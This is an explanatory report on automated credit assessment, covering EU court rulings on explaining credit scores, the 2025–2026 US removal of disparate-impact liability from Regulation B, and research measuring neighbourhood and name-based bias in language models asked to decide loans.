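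The judges were concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it. Under the ruling, an agency whose score plays a determining role needs a legal exception, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

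According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear whether a score could count as a decision than whether the other conditions applied. A bank that receives a score of 10% still has to choose how much risk is too much. Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how banks use it, so not every forecast does. If a bank gave the score little weight, this reasoning wouldn't cover the agency's calculation.

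In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must explain which of her data it used and how, in a way that lets her understand and challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It might be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

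An explanation of the score can still leave out the lender's cut-off, which also determines the decision. If the agency tells an applicant that paying off one debt would reduce her estimated risk from 14% to 10%, she would qualify if the company's cut-off is 11.8% but not if it is 7.4%, and the agency may not know which it is. The Consumer Credit Directive goes further by letting consumers ask the lender for human intervention when it assesses them automatically. They can get an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision.

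### US rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For decades, the regulation that implements it also recognized "disparate impact", the doctrine that a neutral policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. The regulators' commentary applied the doctrine to neutral factors in credit scores.

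In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act does not mention the effects of a lender's practices, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. Supporters of the old rule can point to a 1976 Senate report, which said courts were "free to look at the effects" of those practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

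The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The law still prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims. A mortgage applicant may therefore have a disparate-impact claim that a car loan applicant lacks, though she might have to bring it without a federal agency's help.

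The CFPB also restricted special purpose credit programs, which let lenders serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. These programs had given lenders a lawful way to pursue more equal access without changing the cut-off for everyone. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for them.

Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a case in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

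### Language models as underwriters

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested several open language models and found that minority applicants were less likely to be approved for loans, or were offered worse terms, than other applicants with identical finances. The paper acknowledges that lenders don't normally let a general-purpose language model decide who gets a loan.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a subtler influence, the applicant's neighbourhood. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and made a second version of each. The second version kept the applicant's finances but used neighbourhood details from a mostly White area in the same housing market with a similar relative income. Four small open models then approved or denied each version and chose from nine standard reasons for any denial.

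Three of the models denied the minority-area versions significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the White-area versions. A version of Llama trained for finance denied 50.4% of the originals and 37.3% of the White-area versions. Mistral-7B denied the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it denied both, it tended to list more reasons for the minority-area one, which leaves the applicant more to fix before reapplying.

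Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably help, and anti-bias instructions widened the gap in how often the models gave the vague reason "Other". The researchers included the minority percentage in every application, and a lender could start by leaving it out of the prompt. Other details that reveal where someone lives would still influence the models.

Larger and newer models did better in a different test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, varying only the applicants' names to signal race and gender. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

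The result is limited evidence about lending because the lending tests used only 12 basic credit files, and the rankings could not rule out a racial penalty as large as one that an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any demographic effect measured in the rankings. A name is also a weaker signal of race than a stated minority percentage, so the two studies don't show whether newer models would ignore a neighbourhood's racial makeup.

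Neither study tested whether the models approved the right people. Real lenders had refused every application that Agarwal and colleagues used, so there was no repayment record to compare with the models' decisions. The models also received no credit or employment history, although they could give either as a reason for denial.

Asking a model to approve or deny a loan also combines forecasting default with choosing a cut-off. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's test approved 56% of loan applications, but a lender can't tell from that figure how much risk the models accepted or whose losses they counted. The lender could instead ask for each applicant's probability of default, check those probabilities against its repayment records, and apply a cut-off it has chosen and can defend.
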